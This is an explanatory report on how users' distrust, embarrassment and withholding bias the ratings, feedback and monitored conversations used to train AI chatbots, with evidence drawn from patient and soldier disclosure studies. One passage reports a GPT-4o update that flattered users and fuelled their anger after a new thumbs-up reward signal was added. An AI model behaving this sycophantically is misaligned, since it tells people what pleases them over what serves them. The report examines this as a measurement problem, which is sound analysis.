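# How users' distrust distorts the feedback and disclosures AI training relies on

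## What developers learn from users, and how distrust can bias it

Companies that build AI chatbots depend on their users for information. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn to produce text from a very large body of writing. Developers cannot tell from that writing alone which answers people will find useful, how people will fare when they rely on the system, or what they will do with it after release. Developers therefore collect ratings, run tests and study real conversations. These methods work only to the extent that people say what they think and supply the relevant facts, and people who expect a company or a court to use their words against them have a reason not to be candid.

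### Ratings, tests and monitoring

Preference data record which of two AI answers a person liked better, or whether a person gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these data to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them because human raters could not score them all. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A consistent error in the human ratings can therefore pass into the reward model and then into the chatbot.

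*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at Meta, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, and their choices supplied the main reward. Meta also built models to predict what ordinary users would do after an answer, such as continue the chat within ten minutes, react with a thumbs-up or write a comment. These user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta used only two, continuing and thumbs-up, to pick training examples.

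Ordinary users' ratings can still change a system substantially. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Distrust is not known to have contributed, but any other skew in the ratings could affect a model in the same way.

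Developers can also learn from the corrections users give chatbots in their own words, though how much is disputed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that such remarks helped a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such mixed results partly to the AI judges that researchers use to compare answers, which often fail to recognise a real correction. They asked models to repair flawed answers with and without the user's remark. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the remark and 89% with it; for a small model the figures were 26% and 53%. These figures are rough, because the automated check used to produce them agreed only weakly with human annotators. The check was much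 more reliable on answers that the researchers had corrupted on purpose, where the remark raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. These gains give some indication of what developers lose when users keep their corrections to themselves.

In tests with human participants, people use or review a system under conditions the tester sets. Some of these tests rely on experts. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations and compared a new model with older ones. Other tests give people a task. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a small study of chatbots for cybersecurity policy, some participants worked with a bad chatbot that told them to disable a screen lock. Four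 participants rated their trust in the chatbot as very low but completed the task anyway. A tester who recorded only their opinions, or only their actions, would have missed this mismatch.

A developer can also learn from users without asking them anything, by running an A/B test. The company gives randomly chosen users a new model, leaves others with the old one, and compares what they do. Nie and colleagues ran such tests for seven days at a time. One of their measures, engagement depth, averages only over users who engaged at all, so it leaves out anyone who quits in disgust. A companion measure, engagement breadth, does reflect their absence.

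Deployment monitoring means studying real conversations and user reports after release to find harm, misuse and patterns of use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. An AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar ones, and a model describes each group, so that analysts can see broad patterns without reading the chats. Monitoring can also be used to estimate rates. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This estimate can count only what people typed, so it may miss a user who is thinking of suicide but asks about sleeping badly.

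### What people distrust

Distrust here means users' expectation that a system, its maker or someone who may see the data will use what they say against their interests. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) draw on research about organisations to distinguish distrust, which is expecting harm, from low trust, which is expecting no benefit. Trust and distrust can coexist, as when someone relies on a chatbot for advice about depression but never gives it their real name.

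How distrust affects the data depends on what people distrust. Some doubt the machine's competence. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, sorts distrust under seven labels, several of which, such as incompetence, unreliability and deception, concern the quality of the machine's output. Such doubt counts as distrust in the sense used here only if the person expects the machine to turn what they say into harmful advice. It also doesn't necessarily spoil the data. Participants in the cybersecurity study were right when they said the advice about the screen lock was unsound, and a developer would want to know that.

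Other people distrust the company. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student objected to giving chatbots information that would help them improve, because corporations "never have our best interests at heart". The student was one of four participants who voiced distrust of chatbot owners only after trying the privacy tools. Four is a very small number, but the change suggests that some users are candid because they haven't thought about where their data go. Monitoring relies on that candour, yet it may add to the distrust. Tamkin and colleagues list as a risk of their own system that some users may find it invasive and lose trust in AI assistants.

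Users may also fear third parties, such as courts, police, employers and data brokers. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Nine worried about government access to such conversations, 12 worried about the sale of their data, and two mentioned consequences at work. A user who trusts the chatbot and has a fairly good opinion of the company may still fear a subpoena that the company would have to obey.

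### Four ways of responding

Withholding, or leaving out a relevant fact on purpose, was the most common protective step in the interviews by Kaleva and colleagues: 15 of the 18 participants had done it. One described leaving out age, location and menstrual cycle length, and accepted that general questions would get only general answers.

Shading means giving an altered or softened version of a fact or opinion. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who keeps to "more general terms" on sensitive matters and focuses on the feelings involved. Whether people shade or withhold seems to depend on what the task needs. According to *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), people who tried a privacy tool called Rescriber tended to make a sensitive detail vaguer when the chatbot needed the context and to delete it otherwise.

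Abstaining means supplying no data, by not using the system, opting out of training or never giving a rating. One of Kaleva's interviewees wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but never did. Research on trust in AI has mostly treated abstaining as an adoption problem. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) describes distrust as a barrier to using the technology, although one definition it quotes also includes willingness to "contribute information" as part of trust. When people abstain, developers also lose the data they would have supplied. Withholding is in one respect worse than abstaining, because the record it leaves looks complete.

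Steering means answering to change what the system learns rather than to report one's real preference. A rater might prefer one answer but mark the other, because the preferred answer would push the chatbot towards politics the rater dislikes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing training methods give raters an incentive to misreport like this, and that a single strategic rater can degrade the result almost without limit. The theorem shows what could happen but doesn't establish how many raters steer, and they may do so out of ambition as easily as out of distrust.

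Many people do none of these things. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), ten of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health protected their details in some way and 11 did not. Five of the 11 thought protection was pointless, and seven saw possible harm but put immediate relief first. Interview studies of this size can show that these responses exist, but not how common they are, and Kaleva and colleagues chose their participants for variety and did not claim that they represented American users.

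### Embarrassment and ignorance

Embarrassment produces the same gap in the record as distrust. An embarrassed person leaves something out because saying it is painful, whatever happens to the data afterwards. Eight of Kaleva's 18 participants spoke of stigma or emotional distress, and 14 had deleted conversations or said they would, out of embarrassment or concern for privacy. A deleted chat looks the same to the developer in both cases, but the remedies differ. A binding promise to keep chats from the police may reassure someone who fears prosecution, but it will do little for someone who finds the subject too painful to write about.

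Comparing topics can help distinguish fear of legal consequences from fear of stigma. Most participants felt comfortable or neutral about asking a chatbot about reproductive health in general. Twelve of them often felt less comfortable when the subject was abortion, citing fear of criminal charges. Only three worried about raising sexually transmitted infections, which carry stigma but little legal danger.

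A person may also omit a fact without knowing that it matters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a swollen leg might not mention yesterday's long flight because it seems unrelated. They aren't deliberately withholding it, and a good follow-up question would bring it out. Ignorance can also make users more candid, if they don't know how their chats may be used. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) notes that many users may not know that companies can train on their chats, or that some chatbots let them opt out.

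### Noise and bias

Noise is error that falls in either direction by chance, as when a user taps the wrong thumb. Over many users it tends to average out. Bias is error that leans one way, and averaging leaves it where it was. One formula shows how concealment produces it:

observed rate = true rate × disclosure rate + (1 − true rate) × false-report rate

The disclosure rate is the share of people with a given fact to report who report it. The false-report rate is the share of people without that fact who appear in the data as having it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the same equation for medical tests, where epidemiologists call the disclosure rate sensitivity.

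Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users have stopped taking a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice. The true rate is 10% in both of two groups, and nobody falsely claims to have stopped. Among those who did stop, 90% say so in group A, where people trust the company, and 50% say so in group B, where they don't. The developer sees 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% in group A and 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% in group B, and may conclude that the chatbot is nearly twice as dangerous for the people who trust the company.

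| Group | True rate | Disclosure rate | Observed rate | Observed rate ÷ average disclosure rate (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% | 12.9% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5% | 7.1% |

Surveying more people from group B would not correct this error. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone would put the observed rate between about 3.6% and 6.4% in 95 of 100 surveys. With a million, the range would shrink to between 4.96% and 5.04%, and the developer would be very sure of a rate that is half the true one. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes the general point that systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study.

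Something similar happens when the error comes from who answers. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with figures from the country's vaccination portal. The survey with a median sample of 25,000 was off by 37% on average, and the one with 2,700 by 14%. The larger survey did not draw its respondents at random, so its size made its estimates more precise without correcting their bias.

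A developer who knows the disclosure rate can correct for what users withhold. If there are no false reports, dividing the reported rate by the disclosure rate gives the true rate (5% ÷ 0.50 = 10%). But each group needs its own disclosure rate. The last column of the table shows that applying the average of 70% to everyone gives the correct overall figure of 10% but leaves the false difference between the groups proportionally as large as before. Finding the right rates takes a validation study, in which researchers check answers against a better source. In a worked example by Edwards and colleagues, a rapid test put HIV prevalence among pregnant women at 5.3%, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the validation data included only 32 women without the virus. Those researchers had a laboratory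 test to compare with, but a chatbot company rarely has any independent record of what its users left out.

False positives distort a measured rate most when what is being measured is rare. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. An observed rate of 0.15% could come from a true rate of 0.3%, if half the people affected conceal it and there are no false positives. It could also come from a true rate of 0.1%, if half conceal it and the system wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. These inputs are invented, but the second case shows that a published figure can be too high even when many people conceal.

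Concealment does less harm to comparisons when all groups conceal at the same rate. If both groups in the example had disclosed at 50%, both would have appeared at 5%, and the developer would have underestimated the level but correctly concluded that the groups were alike. Comparisons become misleading when candour differs between the groups or periods being compared, and a change to the product can be enough to cause that. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. A company that released a warmer model might therefore see more distress in its conversations even if its users were no more distressed than before.

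Fear may likewise vary with the facts a developer wants to measure. Among Kaleva's participants in states that ban abortion, six would avoid asking a chatbot about it and two had asked or would ask; in states that allow it, four would avoid asking and five would not. These are far too few people to estimate a rate. If the pattern held widely, though, a developer who counted such questions would find the fewest where the legal danger was greatest, and might mistake that for a lack of need. The question for each body of evidence, from medicine to chat logs, is therefore whether the disclosure rate varies with what is being measured.

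## What patients keep from their doctors

Doctors, like AI developers, depend on what people choose to tell them. A doctor rarely sees what a patient eats, drinks or takes at home, and writes much of what the patient says in a record that other people may read. Surveys of patients therefore give some idea of how much people withhold from someone they have gone to for help, and how much of it they withhold out of distrust.

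In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) repeat a saying that doctors should double the drinking their patients report and halve the exercise. Like any single correction applied to everyone, the rule works only if all patients distort their answers to the same degree.

### Everyday facts and serious ones

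Levy and colleagues surveyed two groups of US adults online in 2015. The younger group, 2,011 people with an average age of 36, came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The older group, 2,499 people aged 50 or over, came from a commercial survey panel, with quotas to match the US population in that age range by sex, age and race. Participants said whether they had ever avoided telling a doctor, nurse or other provider each of seven everyday facts. In the younger group, 81.1% had withheld at least one, compared with 61.4% in the older group.

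People most often hid disagreement. In the younger group, 45.7% had at some time kept quiet about disagreeing with a recommendation and 31.8% about not understanding instructions, compared with 31.4% and 24.3% in the older group. Doctors need this feedback for the same reason that developers want corrections from users. Between 20% and 25% of each group had concealed an unhealthy diet, and a similar share a lack of exercise. People were somewhat less likely to hide facts about medicines. In the younger group 22.5% had not admitted departing from a prescription, as had 17.6% of the older group, and 13.9% and 8.8% had not admitted taking someone else's prescription medicine.

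Subtracting these percentages from 100% doesn't give disclosure rates, because they are percentages of everyone surveyed, including people with nothing to disclose. If, hypothetically, 28% of the younger group had taken another person's pills, the 13.9% who kept quiet about it would be about half of those who had.

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, used the same two surveys but counted only people who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Of the 1,292 such people in the younger group, 47.5% had at some time withheld at least one of these experiences from a clinician, as had 40.0% of the 1,453 in the older group. In both groups, about 42% of people who had suffered abuse had hidden it. Among people who had had suicidal thoughts, 37.8% of the younger group and 37.0%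 of the older group had hidden them. The groups differed more on depression (38.1% of the younger, 29.0% of the older) and sexual assault (28.8% and 41.6%).

Even these figures can't be used directly in the formula for an observed rate, because "ever" covers a lifetime of appointments. Someone who hid suicidal thoughts from one doctor may have told the next. A person who withholds something at 5% of visits, independently each time, has a 64% chance of having done so at least once after 20 visits (1 − 0.95²⁰), which is close to the 61.4% in the older group. But 61.4% would also result if those people withheld something at every visit and everyone else was always candid. *The Clinical Impact of Patient Embarrassment in Gynecology* cites a study by Hurtaud and colleagues with a figure closer to a per-visit rate. In that study, 32.3% of patients admitted to having unspoken concerns during a visit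 because of embarrassment or fear of judgement.

Neither of Levy's groups was a random sample. Their average ages were 25 years apart but their results were similar, so something peculiar to one panel is unlikely to explain the results. But everyone in both groups was willing to answer personal questions online for money or reward points, and the most distrustful people may not be willing to do that.

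### Judgement, embarrassment and the medical record

People who admitted withholding something could tick every reason that applied. The table shows four reasons and the share of withheld facts for which people ticked each one.

| Reason | Everyday facts, younger group | Everyday facts, older group | Serious facts, younger group | Serious facts, older group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not wanting judgement or a lecture | 81.8% | 64.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
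| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Not wanting to make a difficult change or take a difficult next step | 32.7% | 35.2% | 62.4% | 51.1% |
| Not wanting the fact in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

Judgement and embarrassment are the most common reasons patients withhold both kinds of fact. Concern about the medical record matters much more for the serious ones, as one would expect if people fear what others might do with the record. A note about suicidal thoughts could hurt someone's career, unlike a note about their diet.

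But not wanting something in the record is an ambiguous motive, because the patient may be afraid of an insurer or a court, or may just be ashamed for the next doctor to read it. Levy and colleagues list this motive among concerns about stigma. Their survey of everyday facts had another option closer to distrust, not wanting the provider to tell someone in the family, and people ticked it for only about 13% of the facts they had withheld.

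Fear of judgement is ambiguous too, because it can include both embarrassment and an expectation of harm, as when a patient expects a doctor to take their pain less seriously after hearing about drug use. In *A sweating moment*, a survey of cancer patients from sexual and gender minorities, trans patients who hid their identity from health workers most often cited concern about discrimination, followed closely by embarrassment or discomfort, though only 42 trans people took part. Lesbian, gay and other sexual-minority patients mostly said instead that their orientation hadn't seemed relevant, or that the conversation had stayed on the medical side of cancer.

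In other studies, too, people often withheld information because they thought it was irrelevant. Levy's participants ticked "I didn't think it mattered" for about a third or more of the everyday facts they withheld. In *(Non-)disclosure of lifetime sexual violence in maternity care*, most of the women who had not told their carers about sexual violence felt it had no role in the pregnancy, for example because it had happened long ago or they had come to terms with it. Earlier interview studies had mostly found shame and fear as reasons, probably because the researchers had recruited women whose experience had weighed heavily on their pregnancy. Interviews that recruit people because they are troubled about privacy could overstate distrust in the same way.

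Levy's ranking of reasons is approximate. Participants were explaining their own past behaviour, sometimes years later, and may have given a reason that did not occur to them at the time. The survey also did not offer fear of judgement as a reason for hiding disagreement or confusion, so participants did not have an equal chance to choose each reason.

### How much of the silence is distrust

The Health Information National Trends Survey, which the US National Cancer Institute mails to randomly chosen addresses, asks about distrust more directly. Several rounds have asked whether people ever kept information from a provider because of concerns about the privacy or security of their medical record. Patel, Beckjord and colleagues (2015) report in *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy* that 12.33% of adults in the 2011–12 round said they had.

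This is far below Levy's figures, mainly because the question leaves out everyone who kept quiet from embarrassment, lack of time or fear of a lecture. Respondents also had no list of facts to jog their memory, and had to recall both an omission and its cause at once. A rough calculation suggests that these recall demands affected the result. In Levy's younger group, 81.1% had withheld an everyday fact, and the medical record was a reason for 34.5% of the facts withheld. Multiplying the two gives about 28% of the group, and the same calculation gives about 19% for the older group, both well above 12%. Some of the difference probably comes from people for whom the record was a minor reason among several.

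Small differences in a question's wording may also affect the answers. Nong, Williamson and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination, trust, and withholding information from providers*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,029 adults in 2019. Their question mentioned concern about "privacy or security" but not the medical record, and 27.5% said they had withheld something. The sample also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Some respondents may have been thinking of matters they wanted to keep private from the doctor, which is closer to embarrassment than to distrust.

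Which figure to use depends on the question. Levy's totals show how many patients have ever kept information from a doctor, for any reason. For estimating how many people a better privacy guarantee might persuade to disclose, 12% is the better starting point, and 27.5% is a generous upper figure. A developer estimating how many people with suicidal thoughts would keep them out of a chat needs a rate among people who have such thoughts. The nearest medical figure is the 37% to 38% who had at some time hidden them from a clinician. Distrust would explain only part of that. Among people who had faced any of the four serious threats, multiplying the share who withheld by the share of withheld facts for which they gave the medical record as a reason yields about 27% in the younger group and 21% in the older.

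What people distrust also matters, because a patient can believe what a doctor says about medicine and still worry about where their records will end up. In the 2011–12 national survey, people who had little trust in the information providers gave them were not significantly more likely to withhold information, after Patel and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. In Nong's sample, people who doubted that providers use health information responsibly had 2.3 times the odds of withholding.

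Researchers disagree on whether worry about electronic records makes patients withhold information. Ohio State University (2020) reported that patients who feared for their information when providers shared records electronically were three times as likely to withhold something. Walker, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor*, found no significant link between that fear and withholding in either 2011 or 2014, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a tripling of the odds. They did find a strong link with worry about faxed records. Patel and colleagues found that people whose providers kept electronic records were no more likely to withhold information than people whose providers did not, so the format of the record seems to matter less than the fear that someone will misuse it.

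### Who withholds

In Levy's younger group, women's odds of having withheld an everyday fact were 1.88 times men's; in the older group, they were 1.38 times men's. Odds are the share who withheld divided by the share who did not. If 75% of men had withheld something (odds of 3), a ratio of 1.88 would mean that about 85% of women had. In both groups, younger people and people who rated their own health as worse were also more likely to withhold. Women and younger people also had higher odds of withholding serious facts, with women's odds 1.66 times men's in the younger group and 1.33 times in the older group, but the link with poor health was significant only in the older group.

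Poor health may be linked to withholding partly because people in poor health see more doctors and have more to conceal, which gives them more chances to have "ever" withheld something. The link is weaker among people with a serious fact to tell, perhaps because counting only them removes some of this difference in opportunity. Older people have also had more years in which to hide something, yet fewer of them say they did, although some may have forgotten.

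The pattern is different when people withhold information because of privacy worries. In the 2011–12 national survey, people's experience of care significantly predicted this withholding after adjustment, but age, sex and health did not. Patel and colleagues put the predicted rate at 23.93% among people who rated their care as fair or poor and 8.39% among those who rated it excellent. The predicted rate was also higher among Asian Americans (22.39%) than among white Americans (9.90%). In Nong's survey, discrimination was the strongest predictor. People who had experienced it while seeking care had 3.7 times the odds of withholding, even after the researchers adjusted for low trust.

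These findings don't prove that bad care makes people secretive, because a patient who hides things may get worse care as a result. Walker and colleagues point out that respondents rated their care over the past 12 months but could have withheld something at any time in their lives, so the omission may have come first.

Ajayi, Olowolaju and colleagues (2023), in *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns*, pooled the answers of 7,738 women from five rounds of the national survey between 2011 and 2018. Of the 446 women with severe psychological distress, 115 (26%) had withheld information because of privacy or security concerns, compared with 473 (9%) of the 5,243 with little or no distress. When the sample is weighted to match the US population, the rates are roughly 17% and 9%. Women between 35 and 49 were the most likely to withhold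 information and the youngest were relatively candid, so Levy's finding that younger people hide more doesn't hold for withholding over privacy.

This gap is damaging for anyone who learns from medical records. The records most likely to leave something out belong to patients who are in distress or whom the health system has treated badly, and these are the patients whose problems it most needs to find. Nong and colleagues likewise expect software that learns from patient records to serve patients worse when those patients withhold information because they have faced discrimination. They did not test any such software, so the size of that effect is unknown.

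### Whether the rates have moved

Walker and colleagues found no change in the rate between 2011 and 2014. Their 2011 figure is higher than Patel's from the same survey round, probably because they left out people who had not seen a doctor in the past year or had skipped a question. Later figures are lower. Ajayi and colleagues found that the rate fell among women between 2011 and 2018. *Individuals' Perceptions of the Privacy and Security of Medical Records* (2021), a short statistical release from the US government's health IT office, put the rate for all adults at under 10%, down from 15% in 2014.

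*Trends in Individuals' Perceptions regarding Privacy and Security of Medical Records* (Patel, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier survey in which the same office asked the question by telephone. Far fewer people admitted to withholding information.

| Source | Year of survey | Who answered | Had withheld over privacy or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, by post | 2011–12 | Adults | 12.3% |
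| Walker and colleagues, by post | 2011 and 2014 | Adults with complete answers | 14.8% and 14.9% |
| Ajayi and colleagues, by post | 2011 and 2018 | Women | 13.4% and 8.3% |
| Patel and colleagues, by telephone | 2012, 2013 and 2014 | Adults | 7%, 8% and 5% |
| Nong and colleagues, broader question | 2019 | Adults aged 21 or over | 27.5% |

The rate seems to have fallen by about a third after 2014, but the way researchers ask makes a bigger difference than the year. In 2014, the postal survey found three times the rate that the telephone survey found with the same question. People may find it harder to tell a stranger on the phone that they have hidden something than to tick a box on a form. The two surveys also reached different people, so reluctance to admit it may not explain the whole gap. Levy and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their own data. They expected any participants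 who weren't fully honest to understate their withholding, which would make the published figures too low.

Another weakness of the postal survey is that only 36.7% of the people it approached in 2011–12 replied. People who distrust institutions with their health data have a reason not to fill in a government health questionnaire. Weighting can correct for age, education or race, but only partly for distrust, because nobody knows how common distrust is among people who did not reply. Some distrustful people also avoid doctors altogether. Patel and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 4% of people had avoided seeking care or filling a prescription because of privacy worries.

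### Fear of the law

All of these national figures predate the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. Even before then, the threat to patients was at least partly real. Ajayi and colleagues note that medical records, text messages and web searches have served as evidence in criminal cases over women's reproductive choices.

The clearest accounts of how legal fear affects candour come from places where abortion was already restricted. *How, when and where* reviews research from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and describes women who needed treatment after trying to end a pregnancy themselves and hid the attempt from the people treating them. In one study, none of the women the researchers observed said that they had induced an abortion, and all had decided beforehand not to tell. They denied it when necessary, put up with rough treatment, showed no pain and asked no questions.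 Handbooks for women having such abortions gave the same advice. In another study, prosecution was rare but women still feared it, so a low real risk does not guarantee candour.

*Secrets and Their Consequences in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, describes similar behaviour in the United States, citing women in Texas who told health workers about a self-managed abortion only when it had failed. It also quotes a woman in Argentina, 18 weeks pregnant, who had told a doctor that she was considering an abortion. The doctor replied that she could go to prison.

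Patients also withhold less dramatic facts because they fear what officials or professionals might do. For *Potential for Bias in Social Needs Data Collection and Screening Activities* (2026), researchers asked patients and health workers about screening for problems such as hunger and poor housing. A doctor in Florida described elderly patients who kept quiet about unlivable conditions because they wanted to stay in their homes. If many patients do this, a count of housing problems will miss some of the worst cases.

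It would be hard to reliably measure how often patients stay silent in this way by asking them, because those with the strongest reason to hide an abortion from a doctor have much the same reason to hide it from a researcher. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people the same questions with and without their names attached and comparing the answers, as they have done with soldiers.

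## Soldiers' answers on named and anonymous health forms

US soldiers coming home from Iraq or Afghanistan in the 2000s had to answer mental health questions on a form that carried their name. The army put the answers in their medical records and could refer soldiers for further evaluation. This screening is the closest measured parallel to a monitored chat, because an honest answer goes on file under a person's name and may have consequences they don't want. Soldiers can be as embarrassed or afraid of judgement as other patients, and the organisation asking the questions also controls their careers.

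### One brigade and two forms

In 2008, army researchers led by Christopher Warner compared named and anonymous answers from an infantry brigade about to leave Iraq. All 3,502 soldiers in the study filled in the routine named form, the Post-Deployment Health Assessment. The researchers invited 2,500 of them to also answer the same screening questions anonymously, and 1,712 did. The percentages in the table come from Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*.

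| Reported problem | Named form | Anonymous form | Named ÷ anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or post-traumatic stress | 4.2% | 12.1% | 35% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 26% |
| Worry about conflict with spouse or family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 63% |

If the anonymous answers were true and represented the whole brigade, the last column would show the share of soldiers with each problem who reported it under their own names. That share would be only about a third for depression or post-traumatic stress, and about a quarter for suicidal thoughts. Soldiers seem to have been more open about trouble at home, which probably threatens a career less.

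But soldiers chose whether to take the anonymous survey, and those with problems may have been more eager to take it. About 207 soldiers (12.1% of 1,712) screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress on the anonymous form. In the worst case, everyone who did not take that survey was well, and the rate across the brigade would be 207 out of 3,502, or 5.9%, still above the 4.2% on the named form. The same calculation gives 2.3% for suicidal thoughts, nearly double the named rate. For family conflict it gives 4.2%, below the named rate, so self-selection alone could explain that gap. The forms also differed in format, with soldiers completing the named one on a computer and the anonymous one on paper, according to Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*.

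Of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress, 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering the named form honestly. If those soldiers alone had hidden their symptoms, the rate on the named form would have been about 9.6%, but it was 4.2%. Others may have had a practical reason to hide a problem without feeling uncomfortable about it. A former army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that many soldiers thought reporting a problem would delay their return home, although this was never army policy. Some may also have doubted the quality of the care on offer, which would be low trust rather than distrust.

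### A name without the consequences

In early 2009, Fear, Seddon and colleagues gave UK personnel in Iraq a form that would have no consequences for them, handing out named and anonymous versions alternately (*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, 2012). The versions differed only in that the named one asked for name, date of birth, service number and address. The researchers promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody's answers would lead to a referral. All but one of the 612 people they approached took part, so self-selection is hardly a problem.

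Five of the 294 people with usable named forms had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (1.7%), compared with 15 of the 311 with anonymous forms (4.8%). The ratio is about the same as in Warner's brigade, but the number of cases is very small. The odds were 3.08 times as high on the anonymous form, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 8.61, so the true effect could be slight or very large. If one more person had crossed the threshold on a named form, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The finding looks firmer when milder cases are included, since 12 people on named forms (4.1%) and 33 on anonymous ones (10.6%) had either probable or sub-threshold post-traumatic stress.

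The rates of common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, were 18.1% on named forms and 22.9% on anonymous ones, which was not a significant difference. This gap of 4.8 percentage points is larger than the 3.1-point gap for probable post-traumatic stress, but percentages vary more by chance when a condition is more common, and the survey was too small to rule chance out. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.90 to 2.01, so the odds of reporting a common disorder could have been twice as high on the anonymous form. The intervals for the two conditions overlap widely, so the study does not establish that people hid one more than the other.

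If the difference is real, it may be because personnel see post-traumatic stress as a greater sign of weakness than the ordinary strains of deployment, as Fear and colleagues suggest. The questions may also have contributed, because the questionnaire for common disorders asked people to compare their recent health with how they usually felt, and admitting to a few bad weeks in a war zone reveals little about a person.

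The answers about stigma fit the idea that soldiers were hiding weakness. On anonymous forms, 46.6% agreed that they would be seen as weak if they sought help, compared with 34.2% on named forms. But about the same share of each group, 41% to 42%, said that seeking help would affect their career. Soldiers seem to have been less willing to admit shame under their own names than to admit worry about their careers. Studies that ask people by name why they withhold things may therefore understate embarrassment and overstate the importance of distrust.

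### Whether anonymity inflates the figures

These comparisons treat the anonymous answers as closer to the truth. Fear and colleagues favour that reading because nobody benefits from inventing symptoms on an anonymous form. Their argument covers deliberate exaggeration but not carelessness. According to the British Psychological Society, Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues warned in 2012 that promising students anonymity may encourage them to fill in questionnaires half-heartedly.

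A small amount of careless answering could have produced the British results. The checklist for post-traumatic stress has 17 questions scored from 1 to 5, so someone ticking boxes at random would score 51 on average, just above the threshold of 50 for a probable case. If 5% of the people with anonymous forms did this and nobody with a named form did, the rate of probable post-traumatic stress in the anonymous group would rise by about three percentage points and the rate of common mental disorders by about four, close to the reported gaps. The study can't rule this out, although there is no sign that anyone ticked at random, and bored people who ticked "not at all" for every question would have lowered the rates instead.

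Comparing two answers from the same person gives a better idea of how much soldiers conceal. *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) describes 789 members of the US National Guard who completed two measures of current suicidal thoughts, knowing that one could lead to a referral to military mental health staff and the other could not. On the measure that could lead to a referral, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% on the other.

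The published percentages imply that about 46 people admitted suicidal thoughts only on the measure that would not lead to a referral, and about 18 only on the one that could. Inconsistent answering alone should produce roughly equal numbers in both directions, so fear of a referral may account for about 28 of the 46. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the researchers did not vary the order of the two measures.

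Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2021), in *Mental health screening amongst police officers*, compared the answers 90 Australian officers gave their employer with their answers to identical questions from university researchers within the next six weeks. The officers reported to their employer only 76.3% of the symptoms they reported to the researchers. This share was 84.1% among officers with the fewest symptoms and 70.3% among those with the most. It was also lower for constables (64.9%) than for inspectors and superintendents (81.6%), whose jobs may be more secure. If this pattern is real, applying the same correction to everyone would still undercount the worst-affected officers. However, the employer always asked first, and its questions may have made officers more aware of their symptoms before the researchers asked.

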